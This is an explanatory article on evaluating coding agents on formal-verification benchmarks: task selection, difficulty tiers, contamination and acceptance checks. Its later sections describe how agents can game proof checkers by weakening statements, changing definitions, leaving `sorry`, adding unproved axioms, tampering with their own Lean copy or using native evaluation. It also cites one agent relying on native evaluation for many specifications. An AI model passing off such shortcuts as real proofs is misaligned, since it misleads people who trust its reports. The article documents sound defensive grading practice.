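# Comparing Coding Agents on Hard Formal-Verification Tasks Under Equal Budgets

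## Proof tasks, checkers and coding agents

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should and having a computer check the proof. Most programmers instead rely on tests, which run the program on selected inputs and miss bugs that appear only on others. A proof covers all inputs. Engineers have used proofs for compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code, but for little else, because the proofs took experts years to write. The correctness proofs of CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a blog post from the Dafny verification language project.

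Coding agents now write many such proofs. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model inside software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Arora and Spitters (2026) gave Claude Code the problems in CLEVER, a collection of function-sized verification tasks, and for 87.5% of them it produced code proven to meet a correct specification. Tasks that every good agent can solve do little to distinguish them, so researchers have moved to harder ones. To compare agents fairly, they stop each one at the same budget, measured in minutes, dollars or some other unit.

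### A specification, read line by line

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software repositories written in Lean. It illustrates the benchmark's format with a toy bank that keeps a ledger and has three operations. The first creates an account, taking an account identifier and a ledger and returning a new ledger. The second reports whether an account exists, and the third looks up a balance. Code that carries out all three is called an *implementation*.

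A bank should open new accounts empty. The *specification*, the formal statement of that requirement, begins like this:

```
def spec_create_zero_balance (impl : RepoImpl) : Prop :=
```

This line names a statement about an implementation, `impl`. The type `RepoImpl` has one field for each of the bank's operations, and `Prop` marks what follows as a proposition, something one can prove, rather than a number or other data.

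```
∀ (id : AccountId) (ledger : Ledger),
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", so the rest of the statement must hold for every identifier and every ledger, including ledgers that nobody would think to test.

```
impl.accountExists id ledger = false ->
```

The arrow means "implies", so the requirement applies only when the account does not exist yet. Without this line, creating an account for a customer who already has one would have to reset the balance to zero.

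```
impl.getBalance id (impl.createAccount id ledger) = some 0
```

This is easiest to read from the inside out. Create the account, which yields a new ledger; look up the same identifier in that ledger; the answer must be a balance of 0. (The word `some` is there because a lookup can also come back with nothing.)

The agent then finds this in its files:

```
theorem proof_create_zero_balance : spec_create_zero_balance canonical := by
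  sorry
```

Here `canonical` is the implementation being tested, and the theorem is a *proof obligation*, a statement that must be proved before the program counts as verified. The agent has to replace `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, with a real proof after `by`. Lean will compile a file that still contains `sorry`, so a successful build doesn't show that the proof is complete. Vero's benchmark supplies the implementation in proof-only mode, while in code-and-proof mode the agent also writes the implementation and must prove that it meets the specifications.

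How hard this is depends on the code. Suppose the ledger is a list of identifiers with balances, `createAccount` puts the new entry at the front, and `getBalance` walks along the list until it finds a match. The proof is then short, because once the agent replaces the two operations by their definitions, the first entry matches. Now suppose `createAccount` instead keeps the list in order by inserting the new entry in front of the first larger identifier. The search then has to pass an unknown number of entries before it reaches the new one, so replacing the operations by their definitions no longer completes the proof. The agent also has to prove, by induction on the list, that inserting an entry into any list and then searching for its identifier finds that entry. Such a statement is called an *auxiliary lemma*. The task doesn't include it, so the agent has to come up with it.

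In larger programs, lemmas make up most of the proof. Ye and colleagues found that these helper theorems accounted for a median of more than 70% of the lines of proof in the repositories that agents completed, and nearly every completed repository had at least one that helped prove several specifications. Larger programs also need many specifications. The bank's zero-balance rule doesn't constrain other customers' accounts, so an implementation that deleted them all while opening a new account would satisfy it. Vero has 2,705 specifications in all, about 63 per repository.

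### Proof assistants and automatic verifiers

Lean and Rocq (until recently called Coq) are proof assistants. A user writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, which do things like apply a lemma, split into cases or do induction on a list. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved, and the system assembles the results into a complete proof in a formal logic. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to two early systems, Stanford LCF and Edinburgh LCF. Tactics can be complicated or even buggy without much danger, because the kernel rejects wrong steps. Proof assistants also come with libraries of finished proofs. Lean's main library, mathlib, had passed two million lines by 2025, and an agent that finds the right lemma there doesn't have to prove it again.

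In Dafny and Verus, by contrast, the programmer writes ordinary-looking code (Verus is an extension of the programming language Rust) and adds *annotations*, which are logical statements placed among the instructions. The verifier turns the code and annotations into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs of formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects. Often the solver succeeds and nobody has to write a proof. When it fails, the programmer has to add more annotations, the most important of which is the *loop invariant*.

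Take a loop that adds up all the balances in the bank. In Dafny it could look like this:

```
var i, total := 0, 0;
while i < |balances|
  invariant 0 <= i <= |balances|
  invariant total == Sum(balances[..i])
{
  total := total + balances[i];
  i := i + 1;
}
```

A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves. The main invariant here is that `total` equals the sum of the first `i` balances. At the start, both are zero. Each pass adds one balance and increases `i` by one, so if the statement holds before a pass, it also holds after it. The loop stops when `i` reaches the number of balances, so `total` is then the sum of all of them, which is the result the programmer wanted. Dafny verifies the code after the loop using only the invariants and the stopping condition. If the programmer omits the invariant, or writes one that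 is true but too weak, verification fails even though the program is correct. Depending on how the programmer has defined `Sum`, the solver may also need an extra assertion about sequences that would seem obvious to a human reader.

Like a loop, a whole system can have an invariant, which is a property that holds in the system's initial state and that every operation preserves. In a proof assistant, one proves it by induction over the operations.

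The tools demand such different work that a pass rate in one does not carry over to another. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Google's Gemini-3 Flash, with up to 15 rounds of corrections, solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds, solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean. In Verus the models often wrote code that did not parse, while in Lean they struggled to find proof steps and sometimes invented tactics or lemmas. Lean's low scores may be partly due to the benchmark, because Zhao and colleagues accepted specifications that are unidiomatic in Lean to keep the meaning the same in all three languages. Still, anyone comparing two agents should test them in the same verification language.

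### What an agent does, and what a comparison compares

A *checker* here is any program that mechanically accepts or rejects a proof, such as Lean's kernel or the Verus verifier. An agent with a verification task repeatedly runs the checker and revises its proof in response to the errors. In the bank example, it would open the files to see how the ledger works, write a first proof in place of `sorry`, and run the build. Lean might report an unsolved goal about the rest of the list. The agent would then decide that it needs a lemma, write one, and build again. It continues until everything passes, it gives up, or the budget runs out.

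The checker's feedback matters a great deal. In *ALGOVERI*, the models did not have a full coding agent's tools, but they could read the error messages and resubmit. Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny between the first submission and the fifteenth round of repair, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early. So a comparison that allows one submission measures something rather different from one that allows an hour of submissions.

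The *harness* is the software that runs this loop. It gives the model its tools, selects the text the model receives at each step, and sends the model's commands to the computer. Codex and Claude Code are harnesses, and each can run more than one model. Most models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. Ye and colleagues ran version 0.140.0 of Codex with GPT-5.5 twice, once at medium effort, the default, and once at xhigh. They ran version 2.1.191 of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and with Claude Sonnet 5, both at xhigh. When the agents had to write the code as well as the proofs, Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43 repositories at xhigh effort and 2 at medium.

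"Codex completed 27" and "Codex completed 2" would both be true reports of that experiment, but neither is much use without saying how Codex was set up. A comparison of coding agents compares *configurations*, each consisting of one version of a harness, one model, one effort setting, one set of tools and one prompt. Changing any of these makes a new configuration, and its results may not resemble the old ones.

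Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose tools that people mostly use for ordinary programming. A *specialised prover* is a harness built for proving. Yao describes a long line of systems, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, that train a model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completed proofs, and pair it with a tree search. The search tries several tactics, follows up the promising ones and backtracks when a branch fails. A newer approach gives an unmodified general model tools for Lean, such as a way to query the goals that remain at a given point in a proof. General-purpose agents and specialised provers can overlap. For example, Numina-Lean-Agent, one of the systems Yao lists, is Claude Code with an extended set of Lean tools.

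### Why evaluators like proof tasks

A checker grades each proof, so nobody has to read the agent's code and judge its quality, and anyone who runs the same checker gets the same result. This makes it practical to score thousands of obligations across several configurations.

Guessing does not help much either, because a proof has to be right at every step. On a multiple-choice test, a model can pick the right answer by chance, and a program with a serious bug can pass a test suite that misses it. An agent may find a proof by trying tactics more or less at random, but that proof still establishes the theorem, whether or not the agent understood why it works. Kleppmann (2025) similarly argues in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a model makes things up when writing proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

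A checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given statement. This doesn't show that the statement was the right one or that the agent left it unchanged. A careful evaluator therefore uses a fuller *acceptance check*, which runs the checker and also tests that the specification and any supplied code are unchanged and that the agent assumed nothing without proof.

The choice of agent has begun to matter outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). They rule out crashes only at 239 particular entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, on a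 mathematical model of the machine, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. But the work took a few weeks, and at that volume even a modest difference between agents in success or cost adds up to a lot of money.

### The form of an equal-budget comparison

The researchers choose a set of tasks and a list of configurations. Each configuration makes an *attempt* at each task, starting from the same files and using the same version of the checker. When the budget runs out, the researchers stop the attempt and apply the acceptance check to the files as the agent left them. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that pass this check.

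In Vero, four configurations each attempted 43 repositories in two modes, for a total of 344 attempts with 90 minutes allowed for each. Vero gave credit only for a *full solve*, in which every specification in the repository was proved. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 112 of the 119 specifications in one repository and received no credit for that attempt.

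## Choosing tasks and sorting them by difficulty

The choice of tasks comes before the budget, because poorly chosen tasks cannot show which configuration is better. Only *discordant tasks*, which just one of the two configurations solves, reveal a difference. A task that both solve or both fail changes their scores by the same amount.

VeriContest, a collection of 1,007 competitive-programming problems with solutions in Rust, has become too easy in this sense. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs into Lean and turned their specifications into 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The researchers then gave ten of the theorems, spread across the range of difficulty, to nine models at five effort settings. From medium effort upward, seven of the nine models proved all ten, so the test could not rank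 those seven by pass rate. It did show that GPT-6 Luna was weaker than the seven and that Claude Haiku 4.5, which proved nothing, was weaker still.

Tasks can also be too hard. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave eight agents 20 matrix programs to verify. Claude Opus 5.5 verified 12 of them, and the other seven agents verified none. These tasks are therefore useful for comparing Opus with the other agents, but not for ranking those seven.

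Tasks that no agent can solve are also expensive, because agents stop when they succeed but often spend the whole budget when they fail. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in advanced mathematics, with up to $200 for each attempt. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost $29,921, almost a quarter of the $125,606 total.

### How far the older benchmarks are saturated

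A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems solve nearly all of it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) showed that several well-known benchmarks are nearly saturated. The paper's system, EasyProver, is a harness around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with no extra training. Its agents can start sub-agents to try different approaches in parallel, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 sub-agents.

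EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. On software, it resolved all 189 function-sized tasks in VERINA, all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, and 597 of the 600 in NTP4VC. The NTP4VC tasks are *verification conditions*, the formulas that a verification tool generates from a program and its annotations. Earlier evaluations gave language models only a few attempts at each task, and scores were much lower. The best single-attempt score on VERINA in 2025 was 4.9%, and no model in NTP4VC's own evaluation got above 3%, even with eight tries. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving a model tools and far more computation.

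Verus benchmarks are in a similar state. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on VeruSAGE-Bench, which has 849 proof tasks from real Rust systems.

Some of EasyProver's totals include refutations. The system *resolves* a statement by proving either the statement or its negation, and a proof of the negation means that the task was impossible as written. On NTP4VC, the 597 consisted of 588 proofs and 9 refutations. Counting refutations can change a score considerably. Ganguly and colleagues report that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved 160 of the 189 VERINA tasks (84.7%) and resolved 183 (96.8%). Comparing its proved count with another system's resolved count would understate Aristotle's relative performance by about 12 points, solely because the counting rules differ.

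False statements get into benchmarks easily, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that Lean's proof checking does not guarantee a valid benchmark. NTP4VC's conditions come from already verified projects, but its builders then made them more complicated, and *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026), which introduced the set, does not guarantee that every case is provable. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), the strongest agents repeatedly found such errors in the specifications of two benchmarks, and in several cases they proposed a fix and proved the corrected statement.

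An evaluator should therefore let agents submit refutations, at least in a pilot, and remove the false tasks before the real comparison. Otherwise an impossible task looks the same as a very hard one. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave out doubtful material from the start. When Yao drew tasks from a large mixed benchmark, he kept three of its Lean subsets and dropped six others. The specifications in those six were translated automatically from documentation or Python code, or came partly from files scraped off GitHub.

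### AEGIS: generating harder tasks

Because EasyProver had solved nearly all the available benchmark tasks, Ganguly and colleagues built a pipeline called AEGIS to make new ones. It starts from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises labeled Easy, Medium or Hard. A coding agent writes a solution in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into a Lean program. The pipeline runs both versions on the exercise's test inputs and keeps the program only if every output matches. It kept programs for 2,045 of the 2,356 exercises.

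A second agent then reads the exercise and the Lean program and writes theorem statements about the program, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Most are meant to be true, but some are deliberately false, for example because a bound is off by one. Removing duplicates and trivial statements left 11,533 candidates. The pipeline freezes each statement before the prover starts, so the prover cannot replace it with an easier one.

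Programs that Aeneas translates from Rust carry proof obligations that hand-written Lean functions usually lack. Suppose the bank from the previous section adds a deposit to a balance. With Lean's natural numbers, the sum always exists. In Rust, the sum of two 64-bit numbers may be too large to store, so the translated addition returns either a number or a failure, and the proof has to rule out the failure. Aeneas also turns loops into recursive definitions and array writes into functions that build the updated array.

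Even weak properties can take a lot of work to prove. One AEGIS program sorts the values at even positions of a list in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem about it states only that the program finishes without failure and returns a list of the same length, not that the values are sorted. But an invalid index in any of the program's six loops would count as a failure, so the proof has to follow all six. The Rust code is 67 lines long, its Lean translation 281, and the proof file 336.

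The researchers drew 2,000 statements about 1,257 programs, balancing the sample by LeetCode label and type of property. They left out deliberately false statements and any that a quick search for counterexamples had refuted. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement. It attempted 1,997 and proved 1,054, or 52.7% of the sample. The rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases and 31.0% for explicit contracts, and it fell from 66.7% on Easy exercises to 37.6% on Hard ones.

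The other 943 statements remain unresolved, and nobody knows how many are true. Some are probably false, because an agent wrote them and the search for counterexamples covers only statements that the tool can test on concrete inputs. If so, 52.7% underestimates EasyProver's success rate on provable statements. False statements matter less when comparing agents, since they lower every agent's pass rate by the same factor, but they waste money and make the set appear to have more room for improvement than it does.

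### Ways of making tiers

A *difficulty tier* is a group of tasks that evaluators expect to be harder or easier than another group, based on a rule chosen in advance. Evaluators use rules that measure quite different things.

The simplest way to sort tasks by difficulty is to reuse the source's labels, as AEGIS can do with LeetCode's. Those labels measure how hard a program is for a person to write, which is related to how hard it is to prove but not the same. Merge sort is a textbook algorithm, yet EasyProver failed to prove that one 66-line version of it always finishes without an error. That version is a translation with eight loops whose positions in the list depend on one another. Conversely, a short program may rely on an idea that is hard to invent but easy to verify.

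Sorting by the type of property gave the widest spread in AEGIS, because a statement about an edge case may concern only an empty list, whereas a full contract covers every permitted input. Ye and colleagues also found large differences in Vero, their benchmark of whole repositories. Specifications requiring an output to account for all relevant inputs failed most often, at 47.1%. Within a repository, specifications that used one of the supplied helper definitions failed 14.9 percentage points more often than the rest, while references to other modules made little difference. But the names of property types can be misleading about difficulty. The sorting program above needed over 300 lines for "returns a list of the right length", which sounds simple.

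Mechanical translation alone is not enough to place a task in a hard tier. EasyProver proves nearly all of the hand-written sets and only about half of AEGIS, but Serbanuta and colleagues also used Aeneas for VeriContest, and Opus 5.5 proved all of their theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes each. They allowed three hours per theorem rather than 30 minutes, but nine in ten proofs took under nine minutes, so the time limit explains little of the gap. Differences in the statements and programs are more likely causes. Experts had reviewed VeriContest's specifications, which include the input limits of the original problems. AEGIS theorems sometimes omit such limits, so they must hold for a wider range of inputs.

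The AutoSpec tasks are hard even though Li and Wang used a modified Aeneas that replaces most machine numbers with mathematical ones, which removes many of the overflow obligations. Codex with GPT-6 Sol verified 18.9% of the tasks, although it had proved all ten VeriContest theorems at every effort setting above low. The budgets differed, but these results also give little support to the idea that translation alone determines difficulty.

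#### AutoSpec's tiers by program size

AutoSpec has 159 Rust programs in nine subject areas. The researchers wrote a specification for each program by hand and split the programs into two tiers, mainly by size. Tier 1 has 93 everyday programs, such as sorting routines and basic graph algorithms, with an average of 87 lines of Rust. Tier 2 has 66 larger programs, with an average of 289 lines. The size threshold varies by subject, because a typical program on integers is much shorter than a typical data structure.

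Each agent could make 100 tool calls per task, except Mistral's model Leanstral 1.5, which got 400. A call might read a file or run Lean.

| Model | Harness | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 89.2% | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 25.8% | 9.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 17.2% | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 16.1% | 3.0% | 10.7% |
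| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 16.1% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 6.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Mistral Vibe | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

All eight agents did worse on Tier 2, so the split does track difficulty. But the tiers differ in more than size. Tier 2 specifications often involve named theorems from the research literature, and Tier 2 has no programs from the integer or tensor categories. Integer programs were by far the easiest for some agents. DeepSeek solved 8 of the 10, more than half of its 15 Tier 1 successes. Without those two categories, its Tier 1 rate falls from 16.1% to 9.0%. That is still above its 3.0% on Tier 2, but the gap is about half as wide.

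Some of the difficulty also came from not knowing where to look in an unfamiliar library, which a count of program lines doesn't measure. Li and Wang wrote a guidance file with templates for proofs about loops and a map of useful lemmas in Aeneas, but no solutions. They gave it to DeepSeek for the 142 tasks it had failed, and it solved 34 of them, raising its total from 17 to 51. DeepSeek would presumably have solved a few of these on a second try without the file, so the guidance doesn't account for all 34.

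#### Single functions and whole repositories

Repository-level tasks are harder than function-sized ones in nearly every comparison. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested their system, CoCo-Prover, on three sets of function-sized tasks and two sets of repository-level tasks. CoCo-Prover reached 100% on two benchmarks and 60.5% on Vero.

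Each repository contains many obligations, which alone lowers the rate of full solves. GPT-5.5 in Codex at xhigh effort passed 87.3% of Vero's individual specifications when it also had to write the code. An average repository has 63 specifications, so if the agent had an independent 87.3% chance of passing each one, it would complete a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries. It completed 27 of 43 because its failures were clustered, often because several specifications depended on the same missing invariant. Reporting both rates reveals this clustering, while the full-solve rate alone doesn't show whether an agent narrowly missed many repositories or made no progress on a few.

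The number of missing proofs is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In AutoformBench, the average pass rate was 66.4% on tasks with one missing proof and 32.5% on tasks with several. But a single proof can require a lot of work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 208 of the tasks with one missing proof, and in 90.4% of those solutions it had to invent auxiliary lemmas first. When a task has many missing proofs, most of them may be routine.

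Evaluators can also change how hard a given theorem is to prove by withholding its supporting lemmas. Silva and colleagues do this in Verus, but they note that their levels are ordered by the help available and "not necessarily difficulty".

### Fixing the tiers before the results

If an evaluator runs two agents and then labels as "hard" every task that the first agent failed, the first agent automatically scores zero on the hard tier. The second will look better even if the two are equally good, because it will solve a few of those tasks by luck. Choosing the tier boundary after seeing the scores is a milder version of the same mistake, because the evaluator can usually find a boundary that favours either agent.

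In the VeriContest study, Serbanuta and colleagues tested whether a cheap model could handle hard theorems by giving Claude Sonnet 5.5, at low effort, the 50 theorems on which Opus 5.5 had spent the most time. Sonnet proved all 50 at a median cost of $2.17, against $2.73 for Opus on the same theorems. This is convincing evidence that Sonnet can prove them, but the cost comparison is biased against Opus, because selecting its slowest attempts also selects those in which it happened to try a wrong approach. The researchers had also improved the instructions before running Sonnet, and they say the comparison is not controlled.

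Measurements taken from finished proofs can help explain results afterwards, but they can't define difficulty tiers beforehand. Arnal and colleagues found a correlation of −0.84 between the length of Astra's solution to a task and how many of the nine models solved it. The length of the lemma chains in one agent's Vero proofs was similarly informative about where other agents failed. Such measurements also leave out the tasks that the reference agent never solved, which are the ones an evaluator would most like to label.

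A tier label is a hypothesis until pass rates fall from one tier to the next. Pass rates fell this way across AutoSpec's tiers for all eight agents, and across LeetCode's tiers for the one prover tried on AEGIS. VeriContest's difficulty score failed this test because Opus proved every theorem in the highest class. Those theorems took about three and a half times as long as the ones in the lowest class and cost three times as much, so on that set the score predicted cost but not success. If pass rates don't fall as expected, the evaluator should report that and keep the original labels.

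### Averages over mixed tiers

A single pass rate depends on how many tasks come from each tier, which is usually an accident of how someone assembled the benchmark. In an invented example, Agent A solves every easy task and 20% of the hard ones, while Agent B solves 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones.

| Mix of tasks (invented) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 easy, 10 hard | 92% | 86% |
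| 75 easy, 25 hard | 80% | 80% |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 60% | 70% |

Only the mix of easy and hard tasks changes from row to row. A wins when most tasks are easy, and B wins when the split is even. In between they tie, even though their scores on the hard tier differ by 30 points. The remedy is to report each tier separately and, if a single number is necessary, to fix the tier weights in advance.

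An overall average can rank the weaker agent first if the agents attempt different tasks, for instance because the evaluator discards attempts that crashed. In an invented example, agent C beats agent D by 90% to 80% on easy tasks and by 30% to 20% on hard ones. If C's valid attempts cover 20 easy and 80 hard tasks and D's cover 80 easy and 20 hard, C averages 42% and D averages 68%. Both agents should attempt the same tasks, and a crash should count as a failure or lead to a rerun under a rule that applies to both.

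Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks have distorted published results. They attribute the success rates reported in earlier work, above 80% in Dafny and 40% in Verus, to the many rudimentary tasks in the benchmark. On their own set of textbook algorithms, the best scores at the time were about half as high.

How often changing the mix of tasks would reverse a ranking depends on whether the same tasks are hard for different agents, and AutoformBench provides the best evidence on this. Every model solved 129 of its 341 tasks, none solved 59, and some but not all models solved the other 153. The sets of solved tasks were close to nested. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks the lower-scoring one had solved. Astra solved 281 tasks, including 66 that no other model solved, and missed only one that any other model solved. Arnal and colleagues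 call this a largely shared difficulty frontier. When solved sets are nested like this, the stronger model leads or ties in almost any selection of tasks, and the selection mainly affects how large its lead appears.

Because the frontier is shared, an evaluator can also pilot candidate tasks on one or two configurations outside the comparison and discard most of the trivial or hopeless ones. Those configurations should be about as strong as the agents under test. Without Astra in AutoformBench, the 66 tasks that only it solved would count as unsolved, and at most 87 tasks would still separate the other eight models.

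However, AutoformBench consists of mathematics, and all nine models ran in the same simple harness. The AutoSpec results, which cover programs and several harnesses, look much less nested. GPT-6 Sol solved 30 tasks and DeepSeek 17, but DeepSeek led by 8 to 3 on integer programs and by 4 to 2 on cryptographic ones, so GPT-6 Sol missed at least 7 of the tasks DeepSeek solved. GPT-6 Sol led by 7 to 0 on string programs. A benchmark with more integer programs and fewer string programs would have reversed their order. For program verification, it therefore seems unsafe to assume that one ranking holds across subjects, and worth reporting results by subject as well as by tier.

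### Contamination

A task set is *contaminated* for a model if the model saw the solutions, or something close to them, during training. The checker still accepts only valid proofs, but the agent may be recalling a proof it could not have found itself, so the pass rate may partly measure recall. Contamination can also favour one model over another if their training data differed.

Developers of specialised provers can search their own training data for benchmark tasks. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a search for theorem statements that match after one removes comments, proofs and the theorem's name. The developers removed the matches, which made up at most 0.034% of a corpus of 33.7 billion tokens. Benchmarks are so small that even this share could include many of their tasks. A search for identical text also misses paraphrases. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) therefore adds a check on the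 proofs, which strips out variable names and constants and looks for nearly identical sequences of tactics. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports a comparison by overall similarity, which flagged two of 427 benchmark tasks. On inspection, neither of the matching training examples gave away a proof.

Someone comparing Codex with Claude Code cannot check the training data for solutions to the tasks, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish it. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that Fable 5 was trained on informal solutions to competition problems, because its cutoff date isn't public. In practice, outside evaluators need tasks whose solutions are not available anywhere.

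One way to get such tasks is to translate projects into another verification language. Vero's specifications, reference code and proofs in Lean are new, and Ye and colleagues regard this as a structural guarantee against contamination. Their argument is persuasive for the 30 repositories that started as Python, because those had no proofs to leak. The other 13 came from Dafny, Verus and Coq projects, whose proofs may already be public. A Verus proof will not compile in Lean, but its loop invariant carries over, and finding that invariant is often the hard part of the proof.

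A VeriContest task shows how hard it is to tell whether a model worked out a proof or recalled it from training. For a function that reverses the digits of an integer, Opus 5.5 wrote a Lean proof with essentially the same invariant as the benchmark's published Verus proof. Serbanuta and colleagues had withheld the published proof from the agent, and they conclude that the agent found the invariant on its own. This is plausible because the invariant is a natural one, namely that continuing from the current state leads to the right answer. But withholding the proof during the attempt doesn't rule out that the model saw it in training.

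NTP4VC contains little that a model could have memorised, even when the source program is public, because verification tools normally generate verification conditions, pass them to a solver and throw them away. Why3, the tool used for this set, records which solver succeeded but does not store the proof. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* also notes that, after the builders made the programs more complicated, most of the new conditions had never been proved.

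Generating tasks reduces the risk of contamination further. The AEGIS statements did not exist until the pipeline generated them, and it can generate more whenever the old ones become public. Some risk remains because LeetCode exercises and explanations of their solutions are widely available online, and an explanation may suggest the invariant. The same problem affects tasks made by altering old ones. *Pythagoras-Prover* includes 488 altered versions of problems from miniF2F, a well-known mathematics benchmark, and treats any contamination of the originals as contamination of the altered set.

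An agent with internet access can also look up a public proof during the attempt. Arnal and colleagues disabled the network for every tool in their harness, and when they ran Claude Code on the same tasks, they switched off its web access and general command line.

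## Deciding what counts as a valid proof

A coding agent works in the same folder as the theorem it has to prove, so besides the proof, it can often edit the statement, the program the statement is about and the libraries that both use. A checker that accepts the folder's final contents shows only that some theorem has a proof. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives this as its reason for checking more than whether a file compiles.

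An agent can take a shortcut by weakening the statement or by changing a definition so that the same wording means something easier. It can also leave a proof unfinished, assume the hard part, or add a theorem to the project without the kernel checking it. If it also writes the code, it can prove things about one function while the program runs another. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to deceive, and recommends stricter checks for them than for a colleague's honest work.

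### Building the acceptance check

The evaluator first freezes the task by keeping a copy of the statement, the supplied code and all their definitions where the agent can't modify it. For Verus, Silva and colleagues compare each submission with the original project. The executable code must be byte-for-byte identical, and every precondition and postcondition must be unchanged.

Next, the evaluator takes from the agent's folder only what the agent was allowed to write. Vero marks these regions in each file. As Ye and colleagues describe, the grader copies only their contents into a fresh copy of the repository, so a weakened specification or a deleted proof obligation reverts to the original.

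Lean FRO's *Comparator*, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, provides the same protection by comparing two files. The *challenge* is the evaluator's trusted file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The *solution* is the agent's file. Comparator requires the solution to prove the same statement and to match every definition that statement uses. Without the check on definitions, an agent could change `getBalance` while leaving the wording of a theorem about it intact.

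The evaluator then rebuilds the project outside the agent's installation. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, runs the agent in one container and Comparator in another with an untouched copy of Lean. Otherwise, an agent with full shell access could alter its own copy of Lean or mathlib and use the altered version to check its proof. Building a Lean file can also run arbitrary code, so Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the finished proof and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox.

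The replay catches cases in which Lean reported success without a proper kernel check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a Lean bug of this kind, which affected at least three benchmark proofs claimed for the specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Comparator can also run nanoda, a second kernel written independently in Rust. A kernel bug would then let a false proof through only if it affected both kernels.

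Requiring a clean rebuild can eliminate credit for partial work. In one Vero attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 left three pieces of a Huffman-coding library empty. The repository didn't compile, so the attempt scored 0 of 127 specifications, although Opus had proved 116 of them when the benchmark supplied the code. Seven of the 344 attempts failed this way. These failures don't change the count of full solves, but they lower the pass rate for individual specifications.

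#### Listing what the proof assumes

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. When a proof contains `sorry`, the placeholder for an unfinished proof, Lean records a dependency on a special axiom. Listing the axioms a theorem depends on therefore reveals a `sorry` even in a lemma several files away. Vero normally allows only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic, and Comparator rejects any axiom the evaluator hasn't permitted. In Verus, Silva and colleagues search for constructs that assume a fact or skip a proof. The search covers everything the target depends on, including helpers the agent added.

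Vero's grader rejected 368 results at this step. Most used *native evaluation*, in which a proof relies on compiled code for a calculation that the kernel doesn't check. This is a legitimate feature of Lean, and the statements it establishes are often true. In a repository for Base58, a way of writing data as text, Codex with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort used it for 28 of the 53 specifications and properly proved the other 25. If the grader had allowed native evaluation, the repository would have counted as fully solved.

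Whether to allow native evaluation is a judgement call. The Lean Language Reference describes some uses inside well-tested tactics as generally trustworthy, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that bugs in the compiled code have led to proofs of false statements. An evaluator should set the rule in advance and tell every agent, because an agent that knows it may find a proof the kernel can check. Silva and colleagues put the commands for the verifier and their anti-cheating check in the agent's workspace.

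#### When the agent also writes code

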